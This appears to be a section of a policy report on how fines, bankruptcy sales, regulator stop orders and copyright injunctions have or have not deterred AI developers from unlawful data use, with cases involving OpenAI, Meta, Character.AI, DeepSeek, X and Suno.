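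The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the manager who approves a dataset may collect a bonus for an early launch and leave before the fine arrives. The shareholders then pay for the decision. China's regulator addressed this in July 2022, when it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion and also penalised its executives personally. But according to Zhang and Zhu, high-stakes data deals in China became even harder to see after the Didi fine. If they are right, the fine may have lowered p even as it raised F for other companies.

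Some companies obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. Becker allowed for this by including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the causes of crime. The companies that promised the Irish regulator not to train on private messages may be an example, or they may have feared the consequences of refusing.

### When the company cannot pay

No authority can collect more than a company has. If a developer has €200 million in assets and faces the odds from the original example, its expected penalty can't exceed €12.4 million, however large the fine. At those odds, no fine would outweigh a €50 million gain, so the authority would have to act faster and more often. With a one-year delay and an 80% chance that the fine survives appeal, it would need to act in at least 34% of cases. A policy of rare, heavy fines therefore fails to deter such a developer. Polinsky and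 Shavell note that when offenders have limited wealth, enforcers may need a higher chance of punishment to deter them.

Fines deter a company close to failure even less, because its shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Once that is gone, further fines reduce what the company's other creditors recover.

Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Under Chapter 11, a US court supervises a company's reorganisation or sale. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Families had sued over the suicides and self-harm of teenagers who used the service. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and says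 the company blamed high development costs. Lawsuits may have contributed to the collapse, but there is no sign that a penalty for misusing data caused it.

The auction showed how little there was to collect. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the AI models, with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids together roughly equalled the company's debts when it filed for bankruptcy. A settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement would have been almost thirty times that total.

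Users' chats were among the assets Character.AI put up for sale. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

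In November, 42 state attorneys general objected that under the proposed terms the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that it was also seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. In such a sale, the buyer generally doesn't take on the seller's old liabilities, and people with claims have to seek payment from the sale proceeds.

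The states asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) went further and called for a pause until the court knew how the company had built its models. The court could have started with records that Character.AI had told its proposed buyer it kept, showing where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied.

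Character.AI replied that Smirks and Pangs was not a data buyer but would run the service, and that the chats would move so that users could keep their accounts and histories. It also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or associated data of users under 18. But the sale includes the company's models, which it trains on users' conversations. If it used children's chats unlawfully, as Kentucky's attorney general alleges, the buyer could still benefit from those chats through the models. In early December 2026, the sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

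A bankruptcy sale can come with conditions. The buyers of 23andMe's data accepted new limits on its use and still bid nearly $50 million more than their closest rival, though they included the company's former chief executive, who may have had personal reasons to pay more. Another possibility is to make buyers liable for harm from the data they acquire. In Zhang and Zhu's simulation, this produced the best overall outcome because buyers control how they protect data once they have it. In a bankruptcy, it would also give authorities and users a solvent company to pursue.

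## Fines imposed by regulators

Unlike Character.AI, the largest AI developers can afford the fines regulators have imposed on them so far. Regulators have had more trouble defending fines in court. A company can appeal a GDPR fine before paying it, and the appeal can take years. In March 2026, courts in Luxembourg and Italy annulled two of the best-known fines within a week of each other.

### From investigation to payment

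1. The authority investigates, either after a complaint or on its own initiative. It asks the company for information, sends it formal charges and hears its defence. Italy's authority has 120 days to bring charges. The country's highest court has ruled that this period begins only when the authority has finished investigating, according to NT+ Diritto's *Sanzioni privacy, il termine di 120 giorni inizia dalla piena conoscenza*. imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) expects three of the court's recent rulings to reduce unfounded appeals.
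2. If the one-stop-shop rule applies, the lead authority handles the case, but the EDPB can overrule it in a dispute. In a case against WhatsApp, the EDPB made the Irish regulator impose a substantially higher fine than it had proposed, as PPC Land, a trade publication, notes.
3. The authority calculates the fine under Article 83 of the GDPR.
4. The company pays or appeals. An Italian court can suspend the fine during an appeal and ask the company for a financial guarantee. In Ireland, the regulator cannot collect anything until the appeal is over.
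5. In Ireland a court must also confirm the fine, even when the company does not appeal, as the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* explains.
6. The company pays. In Ireland it has 28 days after the regulator sends a payment notice.

### How an authority sets the amount

Article 83 of the GDPR requires every fine to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. For less serious breaches, such as failing to report a data leak, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of turnover, half the limit for more serious breaches.

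Under EDPB guidelines, the authority sets a starting amount based on the type of breach, how serious it was and the company's turnover. It then adjusts this amount for other circumstances, such as what the company did to repair the damage. The authority must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023.

Italy's authority, the Garante, set out its calculation for OpenAI in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

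| Breach | How serious the Garante considered it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis before training, told people too little and did not check users' ages | High | €9,000,000 |
| It did not report a data leak to the Garante | Low | €320,000 |
| It did not properly carry out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered | High | €5,680,000 |

The Garante treated the breaches in the first row as a single course of conduct, so one maximum fine applied to all of them. The maximum was 4% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of about €948 million, or about €37.9 million. The Garante fined OpenAI less than a quarter of that for these breaches.

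The Garante rated these breaches as serious partly because the training data could have included information about almost anyone in Italy. The breaches had lasted only four months, but the Garante gave this little weight in OpenAI's favour because its own emergency order had ended them. It gave the company credit for a new privacy notice, an age check and measures to limit personal data in training.

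The Garante also treated the competitive advantage OpenAI gained from the breaches as an aggravating factor. The total fine was €15 million, or 1.58% of turnover. The Garante did not estimate the value of the advantage, so its calculation doesn't show whether the fine exceeded OpenAI's gain.

### Why fines could work

A fine can punish a breach that has already ended, which a stop order cannot do. A fine for a specific practice can also influence companies that the authority has never investigated, because they learn what the rule means and that ignoring it may be expensive. Because the maximum fine rises with turnover, the authority can choose a sum that matters even to a very large company.

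In December 2021 the French regulator CNIL fined Google and Meta over their cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. Visitors could accept tracking with one click but could not refuse it as easily. Google then changed its banner across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France.

The fines may not be the only reason the companies changed their banners. The CNIL had also given them three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, with a penalty of €100,000 for each further day of delay, so they could not have kept the old banner just by paying the fine.

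### Cookie banners in 30 countries

In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) examined whether other websites changed too. They used web archives to reconstruct how 11,364 websites from the 27 EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein each looked at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. They then used software to find cookie banners on the archived pages and classify their buttons.

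The main result covers the 2,479 sites where the software found a banner throughout the six years. The number that let visitors either accept or reject tracking rose from 73 (2.94%) in 2018 to 760 (30.66%) by 2024, with the fastest growth in 2022 and the first nine months of 2024.

Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries to see whether regulators had contributed to compliance, meaning that a site's cookie banner had a reject option. They counted 287 cookie cases in a public database run by noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, and recorded whether each country's authority had published guidance on cookie banners. Compliance had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of cases and 0.62 with guidance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

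| Country | Cookie cases | Total fines | Guidance published | Sites with a reject option, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | None recorded | 2020 | 60.6% |
| Spain | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019, 2020, 2023 | 43.2% |
| Slovakia | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | 42.7% |
| France | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 | 42.0% |
| Belgium | 34 | €0.6 million | 2023 | 31.0% |
| Poland | 2 | €0.04 million | None recorded | 20.3% |

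Denmark did best, although it had no recorded fines. Slovakia had no recorded enforcement but did about as well as France, perhaps because Slovak websites reacted to what regulators did elsewhere.

Events in France suggest that cases matter more than guidance, although the reverse seems true in this comparison. The CNIL published recommendations on cookies in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply, but the number of reject buttons didn't jump after either date. After the CNIL fined Google and Meta, the number of compliant French sites rose by about 16% by March 2022 and by another 22% by September. Some site owners may have reacted to the fines immediately, while others may have waited until Google announced its new banner in April.

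The two findings are compatible, because the authorities that published guidance also brought most of the cases. The 12 countries with guidance averaged about 22 cookie cases each, while the 10 without it averaged 2.5. (The Czech Republic's position on guidance is unknown.) The correlation with guidance therefore also reflects enforcement. Site owners quite possibly learn from guidance what to change, and then change it because of fines. If so, the French sanctions worked as well as they did partly because the CNIL had already explained the rule.

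The gap between the two correlations may also be due to chance. With 23 countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.71 for cases and from 0.28 to 0.82 for guidance. The measure of guidance is crude, since a country that published it in 2023 counts the same as one that did so in 2019. The case count includes cases of every kind, so it does not show whether larger fines worked better than smaller ones.

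Public concern about privacy may give a country both an active regulator and more careful websites, without either causing the other. The French result avoids that problem by following the same country over time, but it covers only 81 websites. Campaigners' complaints about cookie banners during this period may also have affected the result. One of the researchers works at the CNIL, although the method is open enough for others to repeat.

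When the researchers checked 500 sites by hand, the software had found only 53.2% of the banners they saw. This affects the estimates for any one year more than the trend across years, provided that the software missed similar sites each year. Also, a site with a reject button may still track visitors who click it.

Many sites buy their cookie banners from suppliers, which hardly reacted to enforcement. In 2024, 55% of the sites that used Cookiebot offered a reject option, compared with 13% of those that used Cookies Consent. Dimova and colleagues conclude that site owners made most of the improvements themselves. Regulators had usually acted against the owners, not the suppliers. If the same holds for AI, fining the businesses that use a model may do little to change how its developer collects data.

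Fines may also work less well on AI developers because unlawful training data is harder to detect and correct than a missing button on a cookie banner. The CNIL also had an easier route to a decision. Cookie rules come from a separate EU directive, and the GDPR's lead-authority rule does not apply to it, so the CNIL could fine Google and Meta itself. A GDPR case against either company over training data would normally go to Ireland's regulator.

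### Tracking in ten countries

In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) used servers in Germany, Spain, Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and California to visit 525 globally popular websites, plus 525 sites popular in each place. The global sites connected to 50.5% fewer trackers, on average, when visited from Germany or Spain, the two EU countries in the study.

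Because the study used the same sites in every country, its results can't be explained by EU visitors preferring sites with less tracking. But Germany and Spain are the only countries in the study that the researchers rate as having high enforcement, and also the only ones under EU law, so the lower number of trackers there could come from the law's consent requirement, from the fines or from both. Comparing them with Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa would be a better test, since those four also require consent but rarely enforce the requirement. Even then, the countries differ in many other ways, and a study at one point in time can't show whether a fine changed anything.

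The EU advantage may also be temporary for each visitor, since much of the protection probably disappears when someone clicks "accept". Yu and colleagues found that leaving the cookie banner alone reduced trackers by 48.5% in Germany on 36 of the global sites.

### What compliance staff expect

In January 2024 noyb published a survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals, many of whom monitor GDPR compliance inside companies. About two-thirds said a fine on their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and around six in ten said the same about fines on other companies. Roughly three-quarters thought a regulator visiting an average company would find significant breaches.

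The respondents see decisions that outsiders can't, so their answers deserve some weight. But they were predicting what would influence their managers rather than describing what already had. They also chose whether to take part, and stricter enforcement would make their jobs more important. noyb campaigns for such enforcement. The survey supports the idea that fines on one company can influence another, but it can't show how often that happens or how large the fine must be.

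### The OpenAI fine

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It could also have exposed names, email addresses and partial payment details. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation and on 30 March temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions.

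One requirement was an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content that the Garante had approved. OpenAI's chief technology officer gave an interview to *La Repubblica*, and the company bought space in two newspapers, but it had not agreed any of this with the Garante beforehand. This failure later accounted for more than a third of the fine.

The Garante brought formal charges on 26 January 2024 and reached its decision on 2 November. OpenAI had argued that it was a small research organisation that had not expected to run a major consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it starts using personal data, not once its product succeeds, and judged OpenAI's negligence serious. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on television, on radio, online and in newspapers. OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it appealed.

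The appeal automatically suspended the new campaign. In March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard the case, also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million. The court annulled the entire decision on 18 March 2026.

The court ruled only on which regulator had the power to act. OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary in March 2023, but the Irish regulator did not formally recognise it as the company's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had brought its charges but had not decided the case. It continued to handle the breaches it considered finished and later referred the continuing ones to the Irish regulator.

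The Tribunale di Roma held that the whole case should have gone to the Irish authority. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case passes to a new lead authority at any time before a final decision. The EDPB had written that the question of a new lead authority arose "mainly" with continuing breaches. The Garante took this to exclude finished breaches, but the court read "mainly" as including them. It added that an authority would otherwise have to decide how long each breach had lasted, which is part of the substance of the case, before knowing whether it had the power to decide the case.

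The court did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, which included challenges to the findings on training data and to the size of the fine. The ruling therefore does not establish that OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully.

### Can anyone still punish the launch of ChatGPT?

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) argues that the case has only moved to the Irish regulator, which will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that the Irish regulator can do so. In their view, an authority takes the lead because the company has an establishment in its country, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. Italy would then have lost the case, and no other authority would have gained it.

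The passage the court quoted from the EDPB opinion supports the first view, since it provides for the proceedings to continue under the new lead authority. But the court did not decide what the Irish regulator may punish. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. The Irish regulator's list of fines, last updated in April 2026, contains none against OpenAI.

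In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation, according to PPC Land. No report of an appeal had appeared by early December, though the Garante may have filed one without anyone reporting it. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists nothing after the annulment.

If other courts follow the ruling, a developer from outside the EU could launch without an establishment there and set one up only when a national authority is close to a decision. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. Christakis and Monga warn that if DeepSeek set one up a month before the first fine, all these cases could collapse. Registering a company would not be enough, because a developer needs a genuine establishment that the local authority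 recognises. OpenAI got this recognition almost eleven months after it incorporated its subsidiary.

There is little sign that the fine itself changed OpenAI's conduct. The company had introduced its privacy notice, opt-out and age check in 2023, after the temporary ban and more than a year before the fine. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with these changes. The only new action the Garante demanded in November 2024 was the media campaign, which the appeal put on hold.

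### The Amazon fine

Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 for targeting advertisements without proper consent. The country's Administrative Court annulled the fine a few days before the OpenAI ruling. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the authority had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate, as the Cross-Border Data Forum reports.

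The authority can reassess the case, so Amazon may still have to pay. The authority had set the fine more than two years before the Court of Justice clarified that a company must be at fault to be fined. Authorities now know about this requirement, and the Garante discussed fault at length in its OpenAI decision. Such mistakes should become less common, but the dispute over who may act against a newly established company is unresolved.

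### A later fine on Character.AI

In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the regulator found gaps in the company's privacy notice and weaknesses in its age checks and its protection of minors. The company was also late to assess the service's risks to personal data and to appoint an EU representative.

A representative is a contact for a company with no EU establishment, so the Rome court's reasoning would not by itself have removed this case from Italy's jurisdiction. The fine was very small, even for a company that filed for bankruptcy three months later, and there is no evidence that it changed how the company trained its models.

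### Why Ireland has collected so little

Ireland's regulator has imposed more than €4 billion in GDPR fines but has collected about €20 million. Its April 2026 list shows the status of the uncollected fines.

| Status | Number of fines | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Under appeal | 12 | €4,018.1 million |
| Not yet confirmed by a court | 2 | €0.1 million |
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |

Fines under appeal account for 99.5% of the total. Large technology companies, including Meta and TikTok, brought eleven of the twelve appeals, and an Irish government department brought the other. Irish law forbids the regulator to collect a fine while an appeal is pending, so the companies' fines are not yet due. The regulator said in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* that it did not consider any of the fines uncollectable. Many depended on a WhatsApp case then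 before the EU's Court of Justice.

Large companies pay fines when they accept the decision. Meta paid a €17 million fine imposed in March 2022, which makes up about 85% of what Ireland has collected in such fines. Most of the other payments came from public bodies, banks and small organisations.

noyb has cited the low collection rate as evidence that Ireland does not really enforce the GDPR against big US technology companies, according to PPC Land. The rate alone doesn't prove that. If the companies lose their appeals, Ireland could collect billions within a few years, and if they win, much of the total will disappear. In the meantime, the rate mostly shows how slow the courts are.

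The delay still weakens the fines. The oldest one under appeal, €225 million against WhatsApp, dates from August 2021. If no interest is due, a five-year delay reduces its value to about €140 million in 2021 terms, assuming a 10% discount rate. Developers deciding today what to train on also have no final ruling in most of these cases.

Estimates for Europe as a whole are unreliable. PPC Land cites an estimate that €2.8 billion of €7.1 billion in GDPR fines has been either annulled or challenged. That figure combines two very different outcomes, and it must be too low, since companies are contesting €4 billion in Ireland alone.

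### State penalties in the United States

US state attorneys general can sue for civil penalties, and large cases often end in a settlement. When it settles, the company gives up its appeal, so the state gets its money sooner and with more certainty.

Texas has reached two of the largest privacy settlements. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years to settle claims that it had captured the face geometry of people in Facebook photos without their consent. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion over claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. Each settlement is more than fifty times what Ireland has collected in GDPR fines.

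It is hard to credit either settlement with changing a company's conduct. Facebook announced in November 2021, three months before Texas sued, that it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Google said the claims against it concerned product policies it had changed long before, and the settlement did not require further product changes.

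The threat of legal action may have contributed to the earlier changes. Facebook had already settled an Illinois class action over the same feature. The Texas payments may also discourage other companies from collecting biometric data without consent.

### Signs that a fine will not deter

- The fine is small compared with the likely gain. If nobody has estimated the gain, turnover gives a rough first comparison. OpenAI's €15 million fine equalled about six days of its 2023 turnover.
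- The developer can pay and keep using the data or the model. The Garante did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain anything.
- Other developers can't tell what they would have to change. "Add a reject button" is easy to follow, but a general finding that training lacked a legal basis leaves them guessing which datasets are safe.
- The authority has not explained why the company was at fault or why the amount is proportionate. A court may then annul the fine even if it agrees that the company broke the law.
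- The developer has no EU establishment and could obtain one before the decision. If it has no assets in the EU either, the authority may struggle to collect, as with Clearview's unpaid fines.
- Earlier fines for similar conduct are still under appeal, which gives other companies a reason to wait.
- Authorities rarely fine anyone for this kind of breach. Between 2018 and 2023 only 1.3% of all GDPR cases ended in a fine, according to PPC Land. Many of those cases were probably minor, so the chance for a large AI developer may be higher.

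## Orders and injunctions that stop data use

Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI changed the service within weeks. The fine came much later, and the Rome court annulled it. The effect of an order to stop using data depends on what the company has to stop and what it has to change before it may resume.

### Four routes to a halt

A data protection authority can itself order a company to stop using data. Article 58 of the GDPR lets it limit or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently, if the measure is suitable, necessary and proportionate. If another country's authority is the lead authority for the company, a national authority must use Article 66, which requires exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's rights. To keep the measure in place beyond three months, it must ask the EDPB for an urgent decision. Brazil's authority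 uses a similar test for its "preventive measures", asking whether waiting would risk serious harm that would be difficult or impossible to repair. Authorities can impose such bans within days because they do not have to finish their investigations first.

Ireland's regulator can also ask the High Court to halt data use under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. X settled the first such case involving AI within a month, so no judge has explained how strong the regulator's evidence must be.

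Private claimants need an injunction to stop a developer from using data. German courts grant an interim injunction, which applies until a full trial, if the claim looks well founded on a quick review and the matter is too urgent to wait. The courts can decide within weeks. For a final injunction in a copyright case, the claimant must show that the defendant infringed and might do so again, but need not prove fault. Such cases against AI developers have taken a year or more.

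In American courts, a claimant who wants a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm (harm that money cannot repair), that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the injunction serves the public interest. In March 2025 a federal court in California refused to stop Anthropic from training on music publishers' lyrics because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. The FTC generally has an easier task because it doesn't have to prove such harm when it asks a court to halt a practice.

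The quickest way to stop a use of data does not require a regulator to meet a legal test. The regulator tells a company that it considers a plan unlawful, and the company stops if it believes that refusing would lead to a formal measure. Ireland's regulator got its commitments on private messages and AI agents this way.

### Six attempts to stop AI developers

| Case | What stopped | How fast | What changed | What happened afterwards |
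|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy, and with it the service | Ten days after the data leak | Privacy notice, training opt-out, age check | The service returned after four weeks |
| Meta in the EU, 2024 | Planned training on adults' public posts | 12 days before the planned start | Clearer notices, easier objections, de-identification, output filters | Meta went ahead in May 2025 |
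| Meta in Brazil, 2024 | Training on Brazilian users' posts | Six days after the new privacy policy took effect | Clearer notices, easier objections, no data from minors' accounts for the time being | The authority lifted the order after two months |
| X in Ireland, 2024 | Training Grok on about 12 weeks of EU users' posts | Within days of the court application | X gave up those posts permanently | The regulator later investigated Grok's training again |
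| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | DeepSeek's use of data about people in Italy | Two days after the authority's first questions | No known change | The ban was still in force in March 2026 |
| Meta in Cologne, 2025 | Nothing, because the court refused | Four days before the planned start | Nothing | Meta began training on schedule |

### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI responded to the Garante's ban by blocking Italian users. In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to explain its data use to users and non-users, give them ways to object, keep young children out, and use consent or legitimate interests, rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April with a new privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check.

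The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily. The changes closely followed the Garante's list and arrived before its deadline, so the ban is by far the most likely cause, though nobody can know what OpenAI would have done without it. The ban also had effects beyond Italy, because OpenAI gave users worldwide the new switch for keeping chats out of training.

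OpenAI brought the models back unchanged. The switch applied to future chats, and the Garante did not make OpenAI remove any data it had already scraped. When the Rome court annulled the later fine, it did not undo the 2023 changes.

### Meta's pause and return in Europe

Meta had planned to start training on the public posts and comments of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU on 26 June 2024. After pressure from the Irish regulator, it agreed on 14 June to delay the training. The regulator then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. The EDPB adopted the opinion that December, giving authorities their first common European position.

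Meta used the time to rewrite its notices and simplify its objection form. It also added filters on the model's output and de-identification, which means removing personally identifying details before training. These safeguards were much better, but Meta still did what it had set out to do, which was to train on public posts unless the people who wrote them objected. The Cross-Border Data Forum says the conditions under which Meta returned bore little resemblance to its original proposal, which seems to overstate the change.

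The pause probably harmed Meta less than its length suggests. In June 2024 the company postponed the European launch of its AI assistant, saying that without European data it could offer only a second-rate version. It launched the assistant in Europe anyway in March 2025, before it had trained on Europeans' posts.

A consumer association from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction to block the return, but the court refused on 23 May 2025. On a quick review, the judges thought that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. They gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts, and to the steps it took to tell users in advance, let them object and remove some identifying details. They also saw no breach of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services.

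So the safeguards Meta adopted during the pause helped it defeat the next attempt to stop it from training on the posts. Regulators may see that as success, since a halt is meant to bring a company into line with the law. Campaigners who think the whole practice is unlawful have less reason to be pleased. The Cologne ruling was only provisional, but a full trial takes years, and Meta will have trained several models on the posts by the time it ends.

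### Brazil's order against Meta

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend AI training on users' posts, along with the parts of its new privacy policy, already in effect, that allowed it. The penalty for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil that month.

Disobeying the order for a full year would have cost Meta about 18 million reais, only a few million dollars, so the daily penalty can't explain why it obeyed. More likely, it feared tougher measures or didn't want an open fight with a regulator in one of its largest markets.

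The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta promised to notify users by email and in its apps, make it easier to object, and exclude data from the accounts of under-18s until the authority finished its review. Ireland's pause lasted more than five times as long and ended with similar notices and objection forms. Much of the extra time in Europe went into settling what the law required, a question Brazil left for later.

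### X and Grok

X had been using Europeans' public posts to train Grok for about three months when the Irish regulator went to court in August 2024. The company gave the High Court a formal, enforceable promise, called an undertaking, to suspend its use of the posts. In September it made the promise permanent and the regulator ended the case.

The court application won this promise quickly, but it covered only the 12 weeks of data that X had collected from EU users' posts between 7 May and 1 August 2024. It did not settle whether X could train on later posts. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into that question, an inquiry that takes years. In February 2026 it opened another involving Grok, after users had made the chatbot "undress" people in photographs. The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* reports five active large-scale investigations.

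### DeepSeek in Italy

In January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante banned them from using Italians' data. At about the same time, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

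More than a year later the ban was still in force, and the Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. This stops the app from collecting new chats from most Italians, but it does not affect any of their data that DeepSeek may have scraped from the web while working in China. There is no sign that the company changed its training. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so Italian companies can run them without DeepSeek's involvement.

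South Korea had a better result. After its regulator raised concerns in February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads there, revised its privacy policy and returned in April. A stop order can therefore work against a company with no local office, but the outcome then depends on how much the company wants the market.

### Copyright injunctions in Munich

Privacy authorities have mostly stopped developers from using more data. Copyright owners in Germany have gone further by asking a court to forbid copies of their works inside a finished model.

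GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT for each song by title, using customised versions with online search switched off, and had received recognisable lyrics. A year later, the Munich Regional Court ruled in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025) that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that this amounted to copying, even though the models store them as numerical parameters. The court held that the EU's text-mining exception covers copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but not copies that stay in the model.

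The injunction bars OpenAI from keeping the lyrics in its models and from reproducing them for users through its chatbot. A filter on the output could satisfy only the second requirement. A court can fine OpenAI up to €250,000 for each violation. One fine would mean little to a company of that size, so the threat depends on a court imposing them repeatedly.

OpenAI raised several objections to the injunction itself, and the court's answers show how hard it is to avoid one in Germany:

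- OpenAI argued that a ban would hurt education, research and other users who depend on its technology. The court gave this little weight because other companies offer similar models and OpenAI could buy a licence.
- It wanted time to adapt. The court refused, since GEMA had sent a warning letter a year earlier and OpenAI itself had said that training a new model takes six months.
- German law allows an infringer who was not at fault to pay compensation instead of stopping, if stopping would cause disproportionate harm. The court found OpenAI at least negligent. Researchers had shown in 2021 that one of its earlier models memorised training data, and an OpenAI employee was among them.

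Retraining a large model to remove nine songs would make little commercial sense if a licence were available. The injunction therefore gives GEMA a strong bargaining position, and the most likely long-term result is that the developer pays and the lyrics stay in the model. That is a good outcome for authors who want money. A person who wants their private data removed from a model can't use an injunction in the same way, because they don't want to license that data.

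The order may also affect fewer models than it seems to. According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court barred OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI might comply with that part by moving the models to servers abroad, although the ban on showing the lyrics to German users would still apply. It had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, before the judgment. German courts usually extend an injunction to essentially identical conduct, so a newer model with the same lyrics could violate it too. However, someone would first have to prove that the model contains them. JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* reports that GEMA and OpenAI disagreed at the hearing about whether newer versions infringe.

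OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and in September 2026 the case was still before the Munich Higher Regional Court. GEMA can enforce each part of the injunction during the appeal once it has provided €200,000 in security, which protects OpenAI if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI had asked for much higher security, based on the profit it would lose in the roughly 18 months before an appeal hearing. The judges replied that OpenAI could train a new model in six months and had not backed up its profit figures.

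GEMA won a broader order against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music, on 31 July 2026. This case concerned the melodies of six works, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno accepted that it had trained on them after copying the audio from YouTube. As Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains, the court prohibited Suno from:

- using the works for training in the United States,
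- storing them in its models,
- offering a model trained on them in Germany, and
- generating infringing adaptations.

No European court had previously held that training done entirely outside the EU could create copyright liability in Germany. The judges also applied the American fair use test and decided that Suno failed it. But they based their jurisdiction over the US training on a German statute that covers only collecting societies, so a publisher or record label could not rely on it.

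The ban on training will be hard to enforce. GEMA can test Suno's outputs but can't see what happens on Suno's servers, and it may need an American court's help to collect penalties because Suno's assets are in the United States. The ban on offering the model in Germany is much easier to check. Like the OpenAI order, the Suno order carries a penalty of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets €250,000 penalty per breach* (2026). The judgment is not final, and JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that Suno is considering an appeal.

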